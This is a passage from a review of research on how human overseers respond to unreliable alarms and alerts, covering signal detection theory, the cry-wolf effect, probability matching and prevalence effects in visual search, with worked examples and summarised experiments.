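Equal payoffs are unrealistic where safety is at stake. If a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, and correct decisions carry no extra reward, the second bracket becomes 1/49, which cancels the 49 in the first bracket and returns β* to 1. If each false alarm costs one unit, the overseer with a β of 1 now loses about 3,100 units over the 10,000 alerts, and the one with a β of 49 loses about 8,100. When a manager blames an overseer for missing events, the two may therefore be weighing costs differently, even if the overseer lacks neither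 skill nor effort.

According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people shift their criterion in the direction an automated aid indicates, but by less than they should. An overseer who moved β only halfway from 1 to 49 on a logarithmic scale would end at 7 and catch 51% of real events. By the formula, this is an error if payoffs are equal, but it would help if misses were in fact worse than false alarms.

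### How a lenient detector can worsen the joint result

The low-criterion and high-criterion smoke detectors had the same sensitivity, but the low-criterion detector raised 5,094 alerts and the high-criterion detector raised 181. Suppose the same overseer monitors each detector, with a d′ of 2, independent evidence, equal payoffs and the best possible criterion.

| Among 100,000 cases, 100 of them real events | Lenient detector | Strict detector |
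|---|---|---|
| Real events the detector reports | 99 | 81 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1.9% | 45% |
| Overseer's best β | 50 | 1.2 |
| Real events the overseer acts on | 17 | 66 |
| False alerts the overseer acts on | 8 | 13 |

The lenient detector reports 18 more real events, but the overseer acts on 49 fewer. Nearly all of the detector's alerts are false, so the overseer needs strong evidence to believe any of them, and for most real events that evidence is missing.

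This result depends on the payoffs. If a miss were a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer behind the lenient detector should act on most alerts. The overseer and detector together would then catch 98 of the 100 events, compared with 81 with the strict detector, but the overseer would also act on about 3,400 false alerts. A lenient setting therefore makes sense only if the organisation wants overseers to act that often and gives them the time to do it.

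Limited time can worsen the joint result even if the overseer's criterion stays the same. An overseer who can check only 500 alerts, chosen at random, will check about 10 of the 99 real events that the lenient detector reports. With the strict detector, the same overseer can check every alert, including all 81 real events. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a great deal by adjusting the detector to the overseer's workload.

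In theory, an alarm can never make an ideal overseer worse off, because the overseer could ignore it. Real overseers, however, spend time and attention even on alerts they reject. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, report Sorkin and Woods's result that an overseer with an alarm may outperform an overseer alone only if false alarms are fairly rare.

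One advantage of a lenient detector is that its silence gives the overseer stronger evidence that there is no event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) points out that the best overseer uses two criteria, a low one after an alert and a high one when the system is silent. In the smoke-detector example with equal payoffs, someone working alone should use a β of 999. With the lenient detector, this falls to about 50 after an alert and rises to about 95,000 after silence. With the strict detector, the value after silence is only about 5,300, because it misses 19 events, compared with one for the lenient detector.

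Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is neither acting nor checking while the system is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, and misses mainly weaken reliance. Overseers who trust the system when it is silent can give their full attention to other work between alerts. A lenient detector, which alerts more readily, supports this trust by missing fewer events but also interrupts the other work more often. Wickens and Colcombe note that these two effects may cancel out.

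Their own experiments with student pilots favoured a lenient setting that produced four false alarms for every miss. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because more than half of the aircraft in the task were on conflicting courses, so 72% of the alerts were true even at the lenient setting. The pilots therefore had little reason to become sceptical, unlike a security analyst whose alerts are nearly all false.

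### When checking is worth its cost

The formula for β* applies to an overseer who has already looked at the evidence. Often the real decision comes earlier, when the overseer has to choose whether to look at all. A simple rule follows from comparing expected costs. Check an alert if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the alert is true, L is the loss that checking would avoid, and c is the cost of checking. That cost includes any harm to the work that the overseer has to leave. If a nurse would have to interrupt a drug calculation, c is much larger than the half-minute it takes to walk to the monitor.

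At the large security centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, an analyst would check about 10,000 alerts for each attack found. At five minutes per check, that takes 833 hours, or just over 100 eight-hour working days. Checking everything is worthwhile if catching an attack saves more than that, which it may well do, but the centre would still need enough analysts. For a single analyst with a full queue, checking one alert means leaving another unchecked, so c is the value of the other check.

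L can also be smaller than it first appears. An extra check prevents little harm if the event will set off a second alarm in a minute, if a colleague is already looking at the patient, or if the overseer cannot act in time. When an alert is almost certainly true, checking may also delay the response. For example, someone who smells smoke and hears a fire alarm should leave the building without first looking for the fire.

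Ignoring an alert can therefore be rational, in that it gives the best expected result given the overseer's payoffs and knowledge. This may be called rational neglect. It explains why a competent, rested person might leave alerts unread, and predicts that the same person will start reading them if they become more accurate or easier to check.

Neglect can be rational and still be unsafe. The payoffs may fall on different people, as when a nurse deals with each interruption but the patient suffers most of the harm from a miss. Experience is also a poor guide to p when real events are rare. If 2% of a monitor's alerts are true, there is a 36% chance that the first 50 will all be false, and a nurse could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the monitor is useless. Once she stops checking, she gets no further evidence and may never find out that someone has repaired the sensor. The simple rule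 omits the value of occasionally checking an alert from a neglected source, which shows whether p has changed.

### Judging an interruption without turning to it

The checking rule is circular. An overseer needs some idea of what an alert is about to estimate p and L, but getting that idea may require the interruption that the rule is meant to help avoid. Sarter, in *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing in Support of Preattentive Reference*, credits this point to David Woods, Sorkin's co-author. If a signal carries no information about its cause, people have to stop what they are doing and find out what it means before they can decide whether the interruption was justified.

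Woods's solution was what he called preattentive reference. A person picks up partial information about an interruption and judges it without turning towards it. He gave three conditions for a signal that allows this:

- People can pick it up while they carry on with other work.
- It carries some information about what the interruption means and how much it matters.
- People can evaluate it without giving it their focused attention.

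A nurse preparing an injection might recognise from the pitch and direction of a sound that an infusion pump behind her is nearly empty, and carry on. She has processed the alert enough to judge that it can wait, without looking up from the syringe. An observer who relied on her gaze would wrongly conclude that she had not noticed the alert.

Woods, Patterson and Roth explain in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload* (1998) that people know where to look next because peripheral vision and hearing pick up changes that may matter. Someone wearing goggles that block all but a few degrees of the visual field would have trouble moving around a room. A computer screen can have a similar effect, because it shows a small part of a large body of data and hides the rest behind other displays.

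Experiments suggest that people can pick up at least a little meaning in this way. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes two studies in which instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator and had to notice when an automated system changed mode by itself. In one study, the colour of a light at the edge of vision showed which of two changes had occurred, and pilots misidentified 1 of 576 changes. In the other, a vibration on the inner or outer wrist carried the same information, and pilots misidentified 7 of 168.

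Telling two known changes apart is far easier than judging an unfamiliar alert. Pilots also missed many of the visual cues, especially when busy, but detected nearly all the vibrations. A follow-up study found that people detected visual cues less well against a moving background of similar colour, which modern flight decks usually have. Stress can also narrow the useful field of view, though experienced pilots seem less affected.

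Knowing more about a pending interruption can also improve the work it would interrupt. Sarter reports a study in which 48 people did a simulated air traffic control task while other tasks waited for them. Those who were automatically shown how urgent each waiting task was and whether it was visual did better at the control task. Everyone put off visual tasks longest, since these would have competed with the radar display for visual attention. But people had to look briefly at the screen to get the information about waiting tasks, so the experiment did not fully meet Woods's third condition. Graded alarms, which vary with the likelihood or urgency of an event, also provide partial information.

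Preattentive reference makes it harder to distinguish filtering from categorising. The nurse is filtering if she ignores the pump because of where the sound comes from, and categorising if she recognises the "nearly empty" tone and judges that it can wait. Either could happen within a second and without any visible reaction. To tell which she is doing, a researcher could play the pump's emergency tone from the same place and see whether she turns round.

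### Miller's responses to overload

Woods's three conditions concern one interruption at a time, but overseers sometimes face hundreds. In a major incident at a nuclear power station, alarms may arrive at 50 to 300 a minute, according to a figure cited by Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. At 300 a minute, or five a second, nobody can apply a checking rule to each alarm.

James G. Miller, who studied overload in everything from single cells to whole societies, proposed around 1960 that they all respond to it in a similar way. According to this hypothesis, which Taylor (1971) explains in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, output at first keeps pace with the rising rate of incoming information, then levels off, and finally falls towards zero, with "adjustment processes" making the fall gradual. Something like this happened in an experiment on cats, where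 a motor neuron followed electrical pulses at up to 28 a second, but responded to every other pulse at 42 a second, every third at 61, and every fourth at 91.

Hollnagel (2019), in *Invisible Trade-Offs and Visible Consequences*, credits Miller with the idea of such coping strategies and describes seven, which apply readily to alerts:

- Reduced precision: scan everything, but superficially.
- Filtering: attend to some categories of input and ignore others.
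- Cutting categories: use fewer classes, such as "important" and "unimportant".
- Queuing: put items off in the hope of having time later.
- Omission: drop items because there will never be time for them.
- Decentralisation: bring in other people or machines to help.
- Escape: leave the situation, or deny that there is a problem.

Hollnagel presents the first three as steps that people take in order, moving to the next when the previous one is not enough. His "filtering" is broader than Broadbent's because it includes ignoring a category that is normally harmless. The category might be a machine, which an overseer can recognise by its sound, or a type of fault, which the overseer has to read the alert to identify. Reduced precision and cutting categories are closer to Broadbent's pigeonholing, since the overseer at least glances at every item.

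Queuing differs from the other strategies because the overseer still intends to deal with every item. It works only if quieter periods follow. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes per alert and receives 15 an hour. The analyst can handle 12, so the backlog grows by three an hour. After eight hours, 24 alerts are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait two hours. If an attacker needs only one hour to steal data, the analyst has in effect missed the attack, even though the records will eventually show a correct response. Hollnagel notes that people who return to a queue will probably have to filter it anyway.

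Miller's explanation of why performance collapses is less secure than his list of strategies. Like Broadbent, he treated people as channels of limited capacity. Taylor describes Laming's criticism that a channel's capacity is defined as the highest rate possible with the best coding, which may require very long messages and long delays. A person who must respond to each signal before the next one arrives cannot use such coding, so a breakdown does not show that the signals exceeded the channel's capacity. Practice also changes how much people can handle. In an experiment by Mowbray and Rhoades, people at first took longer to respond to one of four lights than to one of two, but the difference disappeared with enough practice. An experienced operator may likewise recognise a burst of 50 alarms as the usual pattern after a pump trips, and so read them as one message.

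Woods and colleagues describe a weakness of both filtering and omission. The importance of an item depends on what else is happening, so information that is usually trivial can become critical. They cite a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult for this reason. Filtering out an alarm because it rarely matters works on average, but it fails in the unusual case that the alarm system is meant to detect.

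Before the Apollo 11 moon landing, flight controllers wrote rules for responding to computer alarms, because the same alarm number could indicate something trivial or a reason to abort the landing. They could ignore certain alarms that occurred once, and could ignore repeated ones if other indicators were normal. Other alarms called for an abort even if they occurred only once. The rules let controllers categorise alarms quickly but, unlike a rule based only on an alarm's source, included a cross-check against other instruments.

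### Telling the explanations apart

The mechanisms can be hard to distinguish from a person's answers alone. Laboratory listeners had to answer on every trial, but alerts that an overseer leaves unread count as rejections. Suppose an overseer with a d′ of 2 and a β of 1 discards half of the alerts unread, at random, and judges the rest carefully. This person acts on 42% of true alerts and 8% of false ones. A researcher who put these figures into the standard formulas would get a d′ of 1.2 and a β of 2.6, and might conclude that the overseer was less perceptive and more cautious than they were with the alerts they read.

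Comparing responses to true and false alerts from the same source helps distinguish filtering from categorising. If the overseer filters out the source without reading its alerts, responses to both should fall by the same proportion. If the overseer reads the alerts but demands more evidence, responses to false alerts should fall by a larger proportion. Rational neglect is harder to isolate because it explains why an overseer ignores alerts, which the overseer could do by either filtering or categorising. The best test is to change the time or effort needed to check alerts, or the share of alerts that are true, and see whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

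Signal detection theory treats each alert as one decision, but *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) found that the theory only partly explained what air traffic controllers did. Controllers sometimes acted independently of an alert, and sometimes waited for more information before responding. A slow response may therefore reflect a sensible wait for better evidence rather than a backlog or doubt about the detector.

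The predictions in the table follow from the theories and are not measurements. They compare each overseer with one who reads every alert promptly and carefully.

| Derived from the theories | Hits | False alarms | Response time | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Fall for the discarded source, even when its alert is urgent | Fall in the same proportion for that source | No response to that source; normal for others | Never reaches the alert, or leaves once the source is clear |
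| Categorising | Fall for events that resemble a harmless class; rise for an expected danger | Fall for alerts that look harmless; rise for those that resemble an expected danger | Short for familiar alerts | Brief look at the title or summary, seldom at the underlying data |
| Rational neglect | Fall where alerts are rarely true or little is at stake; recover if checking becomes cheaper | Fall, since the neglected sources produce most of them | Short when checking is cheap; no response when it costs too much | Only enough to judge whether a check is worthwhile |
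| Queuing | Unchanged if the event can wait; otherwise lost through delay | Unchanged | Grows with the backlog | Arrives late, then is as thorough as usual |

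## Experiments on responses to unreliable alarms

Laboratory experiments can test theories of how overseers respond, because the experimenter decides which alarms are true. In a typical study, students do one task, such as keeping a cursor on a target, while an alarm system monitors a second task for them. The experimenter sets how often the alarms are true and records whether and how quickly each student responds.

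### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

Researchers usually trace the cry-wolf effect to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz and his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, on the psychology of false alarms. Onnasch and colleagues cite the book for the extreme case, in which people have had so many false alarms that they refuse to respond at all.

A milder reaction to unreliable alarms is to respond more slowly. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded at once when 39% or more of the alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. The point at which people slowed down would probably shift if misses had worse consequences or responses took less effort, since both affect how much evidence a person should demand.

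People can also respond to some alarms and not others. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested how people responded to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to every alarm or to none.

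Matching sounds reasonable, but it earns less than an all-or-none strategy when the person cannot tell true alarms from false ones and the payoffs are fixed. Suppose that each correct decision earns one point, that a share q of the alarms is true, and that the person responds to a share r of them, chosen at random. The expected score per alarm is

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

The first term counts responses to true alarms, and the second counts false alarms that the person leaves alone. Raising r changes the score by 2q − 1 times the increase. On average, the person therefore scores highest by responding to every alarm if more than half are true, and to none if fewer than half are. Someone who matches sets r equal to q and scores q² + (1 − q)².

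| Share of alarms that are true | Correct per 100 if always responding | Correct per 100 if never responding | Correct per 100 if matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 75 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 82 |

When 25% of alarms are true, a matcher responds to 25 in every 100. But only about 6 of those 25 are true, because the matcher is guessing which ones to answer.

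Unequal payoffs can change whether it is better to respond to every alarm or to none, but matching the response rate to the share of true alarms still earns less than the better of those two. Suppose that responding to a true alarm saves 10 units and responding to a false one loses 1. If 25% of alarms are true, the average response is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 units. Responding to all 100 alarms then earns 175 units, while matching, which means responding to only 25 of them, earns about 44.

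Matching also occurs outside alarm tasks. Ellerby and Tunney write in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* that people tend to spread their choices between options that pay off at random, even when this reduces their total reward. People may do this because they are looking for a pattern in a random sequence.

At work, the consequences of responding to or ignoring an alarm often vary. A nurse may be able to handle one interruption during a drug round but not ten, so responding to some alarms could be better than responding to all or none.

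A response rate that equals the share of true alarms does not prove that someone is guessing. If 25% of alarms are true, a nurse who responds to every true alarm and no false ones will respond to 25% of all alarms. Someone who responds to 25% of alarms at random will have the same overall rate, but will respond to 25% of the true alarms and 25% of the false ones, giving a d′ of zero.

### Are compliance and reliance independent?

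Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use automated warnings, argued in the early 2000s that false alarms should reduce only compliance (acting when there is an alert), and that missed events should reduce only reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert).

An ideal overseer would decide how to treat alerts based on their positive predictive value, which falls as false alarms increase. The overseer would decide how to treat silence based on the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases without an event, which falls as misses increase.

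Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; published as a journal article in 2007) tested responses to unreliable alarms in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In the experiment, 32 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target while checking whether a gauge had left its safe range, which took some mental arithmetic. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 main trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

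In the third group, silence always meant that the gauge was fine. If Meyer was right, these participants should have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, and tracked the target as well as the group with the perfect alarm. They tracked it significantly worse, even in trials where no alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, whereas misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

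Preparing to check the alarm could also explain why the third group's tracking suffered. The alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so these participants had good reason to expect it. They may have worked out the gauge's safe range in advance so that they could judge the alarm quickly when it came. This would have hurt their tracking even if they fully trusted the alarm when it was silent.

Participants' sensitivity to failures (d′) was 3.03 without an alarm, 2.61 with the alarm that missed failures and 2.04 with the one that raised false alarms. Their response criterion (β) did not differ significantly between groups. Participants with the false-alarm-prone system accepted 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones. They were worse at telling which alarms to believe, but had not stopped believing them, which is what the cry-wolf effect would predict. However, each group had only about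 eight people, so the study could easily have missed a real change in criterion.

Alarms that miss faults can hurt performance on other tasks even when people compensate for the misses. Onnasch and colleagues gave students a simulated flight task with alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of faults and never gave a false alarm. Every group with an alarm did better on the monitored task than a group without one. But students with the least reliable alarm had to devote more attention to monitoring, and their relative performance on another task declined.

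Onnasch and colleagues also cite Wickens and Dixon's analysis of 22 studies, which found that people did worse with an aid than without one when the aid was less than about 70% reliable. This threshold is hard to apply where events are rare. If reliability means the share of all cases the system gets right, the low-criterion smoke detector from the opening example is 95% reliable, although 98% of its alarms are false.

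### When people can check an alarm

Participants in many of these studies had to decide how to respond from the alarm alone. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in total to find out how responses change when people can cross-check the alarms. Participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm system while also doing one or two other tasks. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

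In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When half of the alarms or fewer were true, most participants used one of two strategies, both of which left many alarms unanswered. In the second experiment, participants could check the underlying data, but doing so took time away from another task. The cry-wolf effect was much smaller in this experiment than in the first.

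This result is hard to explain by habituation. The alarms were repeated in both experiments, so if people had become used to the sound, they should have ignored it in both. The result fits better with the idea that people ignore a doubtful alarm when they have no good way to check whether it is real.

Checking took more effort in the third experiment, and the benefit remained. In the fourth, participants had an additional task, which did affect the result. Under the checking rule, the effort of a check and the disruption of other work are both reasons not to check. Only the disruption had an effect here, though the extra effort in the third experiment may have been too small to matter. In a hospital, an easy way to verify alarms may therefore not help much if nurses have no time to use it.

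The researchers varied the share of true alarms by changing how common real faults were. This complicates the comparison between groups because it also changed how often silence was correct. In the group where 90% of the alarms were true, silence was correct only 41% of the time, so participants had to worry much more about missed faults than those whose alarms were mostly false.

Being able to check an alarm seems to affect whether people respond to all alarms or none. Manzey and colleagues describe a review by Bliss of his own studies, in which at most 12% of participants responded in this all-or-none way when they could check, compared with up to 52% when they could not. A check provides new evidence, so it can raise d′ (the ability to tell true alarms from false ones) as well as change how willing people are to respond. A rise in correct responses after designers add a cross-check therefore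 does not prove that people trust the alarm more.

### Alarms that state their own likelihood

A likelihood alarm shows the overseer how likely the event is to be real. For example, it might display "Warning" when a fault is possible and "Alarm" when one is probable. Designers hope this will keep the high hit rate of a low threshold while helping people decide which alerts deserve attention.

*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) compared a likelihood alarm with an ordinary alarm. Sixty students controlled a simulated water system while responding to alarms about two possible faults. The ordinary alarm was correct half the time. The likelihood alarm signalled "Alarm" when there was a 90% chance of a fault and "Warning" when there was a 10% chance. Students first decided whether to acknowledge an alarm. Acknowledging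 it brought up the fault's indicators, and students then diagnosed the fault.

The researchers measured sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the first fault, students' decisions about which alarms to acknowledge scored 0.92 with the likelihood alarm and 0.47 with the ordinary one. But most of this gain came from the alarm itself, because nobody can choose better than chance between alarms that all look the same when half of them are true. Diagnosis was a better test of the students' own judgement because they could see the indicators, and sensitivity there rose less, from 0.92 to 0.97.

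Students also tended not to respond to "Warning". That was usually correct, but one warning in ten was a real fault. A likelihood alarm helps people categorise alerts but carries the usual risk that a label can make a real event seem harmless.

Colcombe's (2006) doctoral thesis on cockpit displays of nearby aircraft, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, found less benefit. Higher false-alarm rates worsened tracking and made working memory less accurate, and stating the likelihood did not eliminate these effects. The two studies measured different things, so both results may hold. A label can help someone decide correctly that an alert does not matter, but by then the alert has already interrupted their other work.

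### Trust, self-confidence and feedback

One theory is that people ignore good alarms because they overrate their own judgement. On this theory, they compare their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves and follow whichever is higher. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested this with 80 students in Tel Aviv. The students used the lengths of bars on a screen to judge whether a product was faulty, first alone and then with an automated aid that recommended "Sort out" or "Pass". Half of the products were faulty, and right and wrong decisions carried equal points.

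The students had an average d′ of 1.79 when working alone. Half of them then worked with an accurate aid, which had a d′ of 2.6 and gave the right recommendation 90% of the time. The rest worked with a weak aid, which had a d′ of 1.05 and was right 70% of the time. Within each group, half the students were told after every decision whether they had been right.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance as how far a "Sort out" recommendation lowered a student's criterion compared with working alone, and reliance as how far a "Pass" recommendation raised it. These shifts can be compared with those of an ideal user. By the formula for the best criterion, an ideal user with a d′ of 1.79 would shift by about 1.2 standard deviations for the accurate aid and 0.5 for the weak one, if the aid's errors were unrelated to the user's own.

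| Aid | Feedback | Compliance | Reliance | Best shift (calculated) | d′ of student and aid together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Accurate | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Weak | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Weak | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students relied too little on the accurate aid, and their joint d′ was well below what the aid would have achieved alone. With feedback, they relied on it about the right amount, and their joint d′ nearly equalled the aid's own.

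Students did worse with the weak aid than they had alone. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students should have ignored it, but the size of the shifts suggests another explanation. If the aid's errors were unrelated to the students' errors, shifts this small should have raised their joint d′ to about 2. Perhaps students looked at the bars less carefully once they had help, or tired during the aided block, which had 200 trials compared with 60 in the unaided block. Either would lower sensitivity, whereas overweighting a bad recommendation is an error of criterion.

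The results did not support the theory about trust and confidence. Students who trusted the aid more after training relied on it more, but their self-confidence predicted neither compliance nor reliance. Feedback made students use the aid more without changing how much they said they trusted it. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat an aid as a teammate, feeling that they should contribute to the decision themselves and also give some weight to the aid's output, however good or bad it is. The experiment did not test this explanation.

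### Intrusion alarms that are mostly false

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) examined responses to unreliable alarms in network security. Volunteers at a university played junior analysts and decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst. The alarms were for "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them between the logins. Harmless causes included mobile devices and private networks that disguise a user's location.

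The analysis covered 51 people. One group reviewed 25 true and 25 false alarms (50% false), and the other reviewed 7 true and 43 false alarms (86% false). The participants did not know these percentages and received no feedback on their decisions.

| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated ("sensitivity") | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true (precision) | 80% | 33% |
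| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The study reports that precision was 47% lower in the second group, meaning 47 percentage points. Most of this difference would appear even if both groups judged alarms in the same way. An analyst who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would escalate 20 true and 5 false alarms in the first group, a precision of 80%, and about 6 true and 9 false alarms in the second, a precision of 39%. The average share of correct decisions was almost identical in the two groups, at 75% and 76%. Fewer false alarms would save senior analysts a lot of wasted work, but the experiment does not show that junior analysts would judge alarms more accurately.

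The study found no significant difference in sensitivity, which here means the hit rate rather than d′. An analyst could reach 100% on this measure by escalating everything. The test was also weak because the second group had only seven true alarms, and a single decision changed a participant's hit rate by 14 percentage points. Average hit rates were 78% and 69%, so there may have been a real decline.

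The second group took 40% longer. If these participants had learned to dismiss alarms as probably false, they should have been faster. They may have had to look harder for the few true alarms, or false alarms may take longer to judge because there are more harmless explanations to consider. The study did not compare the time people spent on true and false alarms.

It cites an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues that offers better evidence of a change in sensitivity. People trained on network events of which 52% were threats later had more hits and fewer false alarms on the same test than people trained on a set with 12%. A lower criterion would have increased both hits and false alarms. People who see few true cases seem to have less chance to learn what one looks like.

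### Drivers who ignore a fairly good warning

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found that drivers did not use a good warning more than a poor one, as they would if they matched their responses to an alarm's reliability. They showed licensed drivers short dashcam clips, some with beeps to warn of a hazard. In a first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, so no beep was false. The beeps sped up drivers' responses even when they came a tenth of a second after the hazard began.

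In a second experiment with 48 new drivers, only half of the clips contained a hazard, and some beeps were false alarms. The presence or absence of a beep correctly indicated whether a clip contained a hazard 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. The beeps did not help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately.

The drivers in the 50% group were right to ignore the beeps, which came equally often with and without a hazard and so carried no information. In the 80% group, a beep raised the chance of a hazard from 50% to 80%, so drivers who ignored it gave up useful evidence. But the beep could have improved their accuracy only a little, because drivers were already about 93% accurate. It might have helped tired or distracted drivers.

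Drivers did hear the beeps, because in clips without a hazard they answered "no hazard" faster if a beep had sounded. Song and Wolfe suspect that the number of false alarms matters as well as their share, since even the 80% group heard at least 20 false alarms in one session. Hazards were also less common in the second experiment than in the first, so false alarms may not be the only reason the beeps stopped helping.

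A single false alarm can slow people's response to the next alarm, but the effect can fade once they have seen the system work. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts and Their Impact*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) had 80 people drive a simulator and warned them three times that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. One of the first two warnings was false. Drivers whose first warning was false delayed the next emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first warning was true. By the third warning, when both groups had received one true and one false warning, the order no longer made a difference.

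### Limits of short sessions with students

Few of these experiments can show whether unreliable alarms affect sensitivity or the criterion. Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment comes closest to showing this, because they also measured each student's performance without an aid. Dixon and colleagues separated the two measures, but in much smaller groups. The response rates reported by Bliss and colleagues and the delays in the emergency-vehicle study show that behaviour changed, but either a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion could have caused the change.

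Most participants were students who worked for about an hour and lost at most a few points or a small bonus if they missed something. Wiczorek and Meyer argue that students and professionals probably share the same basic mechanisms. That is plausible for a general habit such as probability matching, but less so for the point at which someone stops responding. Professionals know their equipment and may recognise a false alarm that a student could not. They also have to answer for a miss, which should make them respond more readily, but they hear the same alarms for years, which may make them respond less readily. Evidence of how controllers treat real conflict alerts, for instance, has to come from workplace records.

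Events that participants must detect are also far more common in the laboratory than in real life. In the experiments, half of the gauges failed and half of the products were faulty, and Song and Wolfe point out that no driver meets 100 near-collisions in an hour. An analyst at the large security centre described earlier would see about 10,000 alerts for each true one, and a one-hour session cannot reproduce the expectations that analyst develops.

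## Experiments on where in processing an alert is lost

An overseer can miss a real event by never perceiving it, by perceiving it but requiring more evidence than is available, or by giving up the search before reaching it. Most experiments on unreliable alarms recorded only whether and how quickly people responded, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Visual search experiments can distinguish them better, because researchers also record how long people look before giving up and sometimes where they look.

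In a visual search, a person looks for a target among other items, such as a knife in an X-ray image of a bag, and reports whether it is there. Researchers in this field call the base rate, the share of trials that contain a target, "prevalence".

### Misses rise when targets are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often targets appeared in an artificial baggage search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses when targets are rare is known as the prevalence effect.

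Training does not remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, report that trained screeners miss rare targets too. The problem may be worse for kinds of target that are themselves very rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from a phone game about airport screening and found very poor detection of the rarest items. Its example is breast screening, where about 0.5% of women have cancer but one specific sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Similarly, a hospital ward might have many true alarms but one type of alarm that is almost never true.

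The effect seems to be mainly a change of criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1–30%) with medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 publications. At low prevalence, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

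The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to show larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. But Caruso and colleagues estimate that nearly all future studies should show a shift in the same direction.

Categorising, which Broadbent called pigeonholing, is expected to make the criterion stricter without changing sensitivity. The person sees the item but classes it as harmless because nearly everything is harmless. However, a searcher makes many small decisions about each bag, and a single "present" or "absent" answer does not show which of them went wrong.

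### Stricter judgement and shorter searches

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tried to separate those decisions. They first tested whether people miss rare targets simply because they get into the habit of giving the common answer quickly. In a simulated baggage search where 98% of bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms but did not answer "present" any faster, so a habit of answering quickly was not enough to explain the errors.

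In another experiment, they varied prevalence in a smooth wave between 100% and 0%. As targets became rarer, people's criterion became stricter and they answered "absent" sooner. Their sensitivity did not follow the wave, and neither did the time they took to answer "present". Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects two settings:

- The item criterion is how much evidence a person needs to accept an item as the target.
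- The quitting threshold determines how long a person searches without success before answering "absent".

An invented example shows why answers alone may not reveal the second setting. Suppose each bag holds ten items. A careful searcher inspects all ten, recognises a weapon 95% of the time, and mistakes each harmless item for a weapon 1% of the time. A hurried searcher judges items the same way but inspects only seven, chosen at random. A strict searcher inspects all ten but demands so much evidence that she recognises only 67% of weapons. The table excludes cases in which a searcher stops a bag containing a weapon only because she mistook a harmless item for one.

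| Searcher | Weapons caught | Harmless bags wrongly stopped | d′ calculated from whole bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 9.6% | 3.0 |
| Hurried | 67% | 6.8% | 1.9 |
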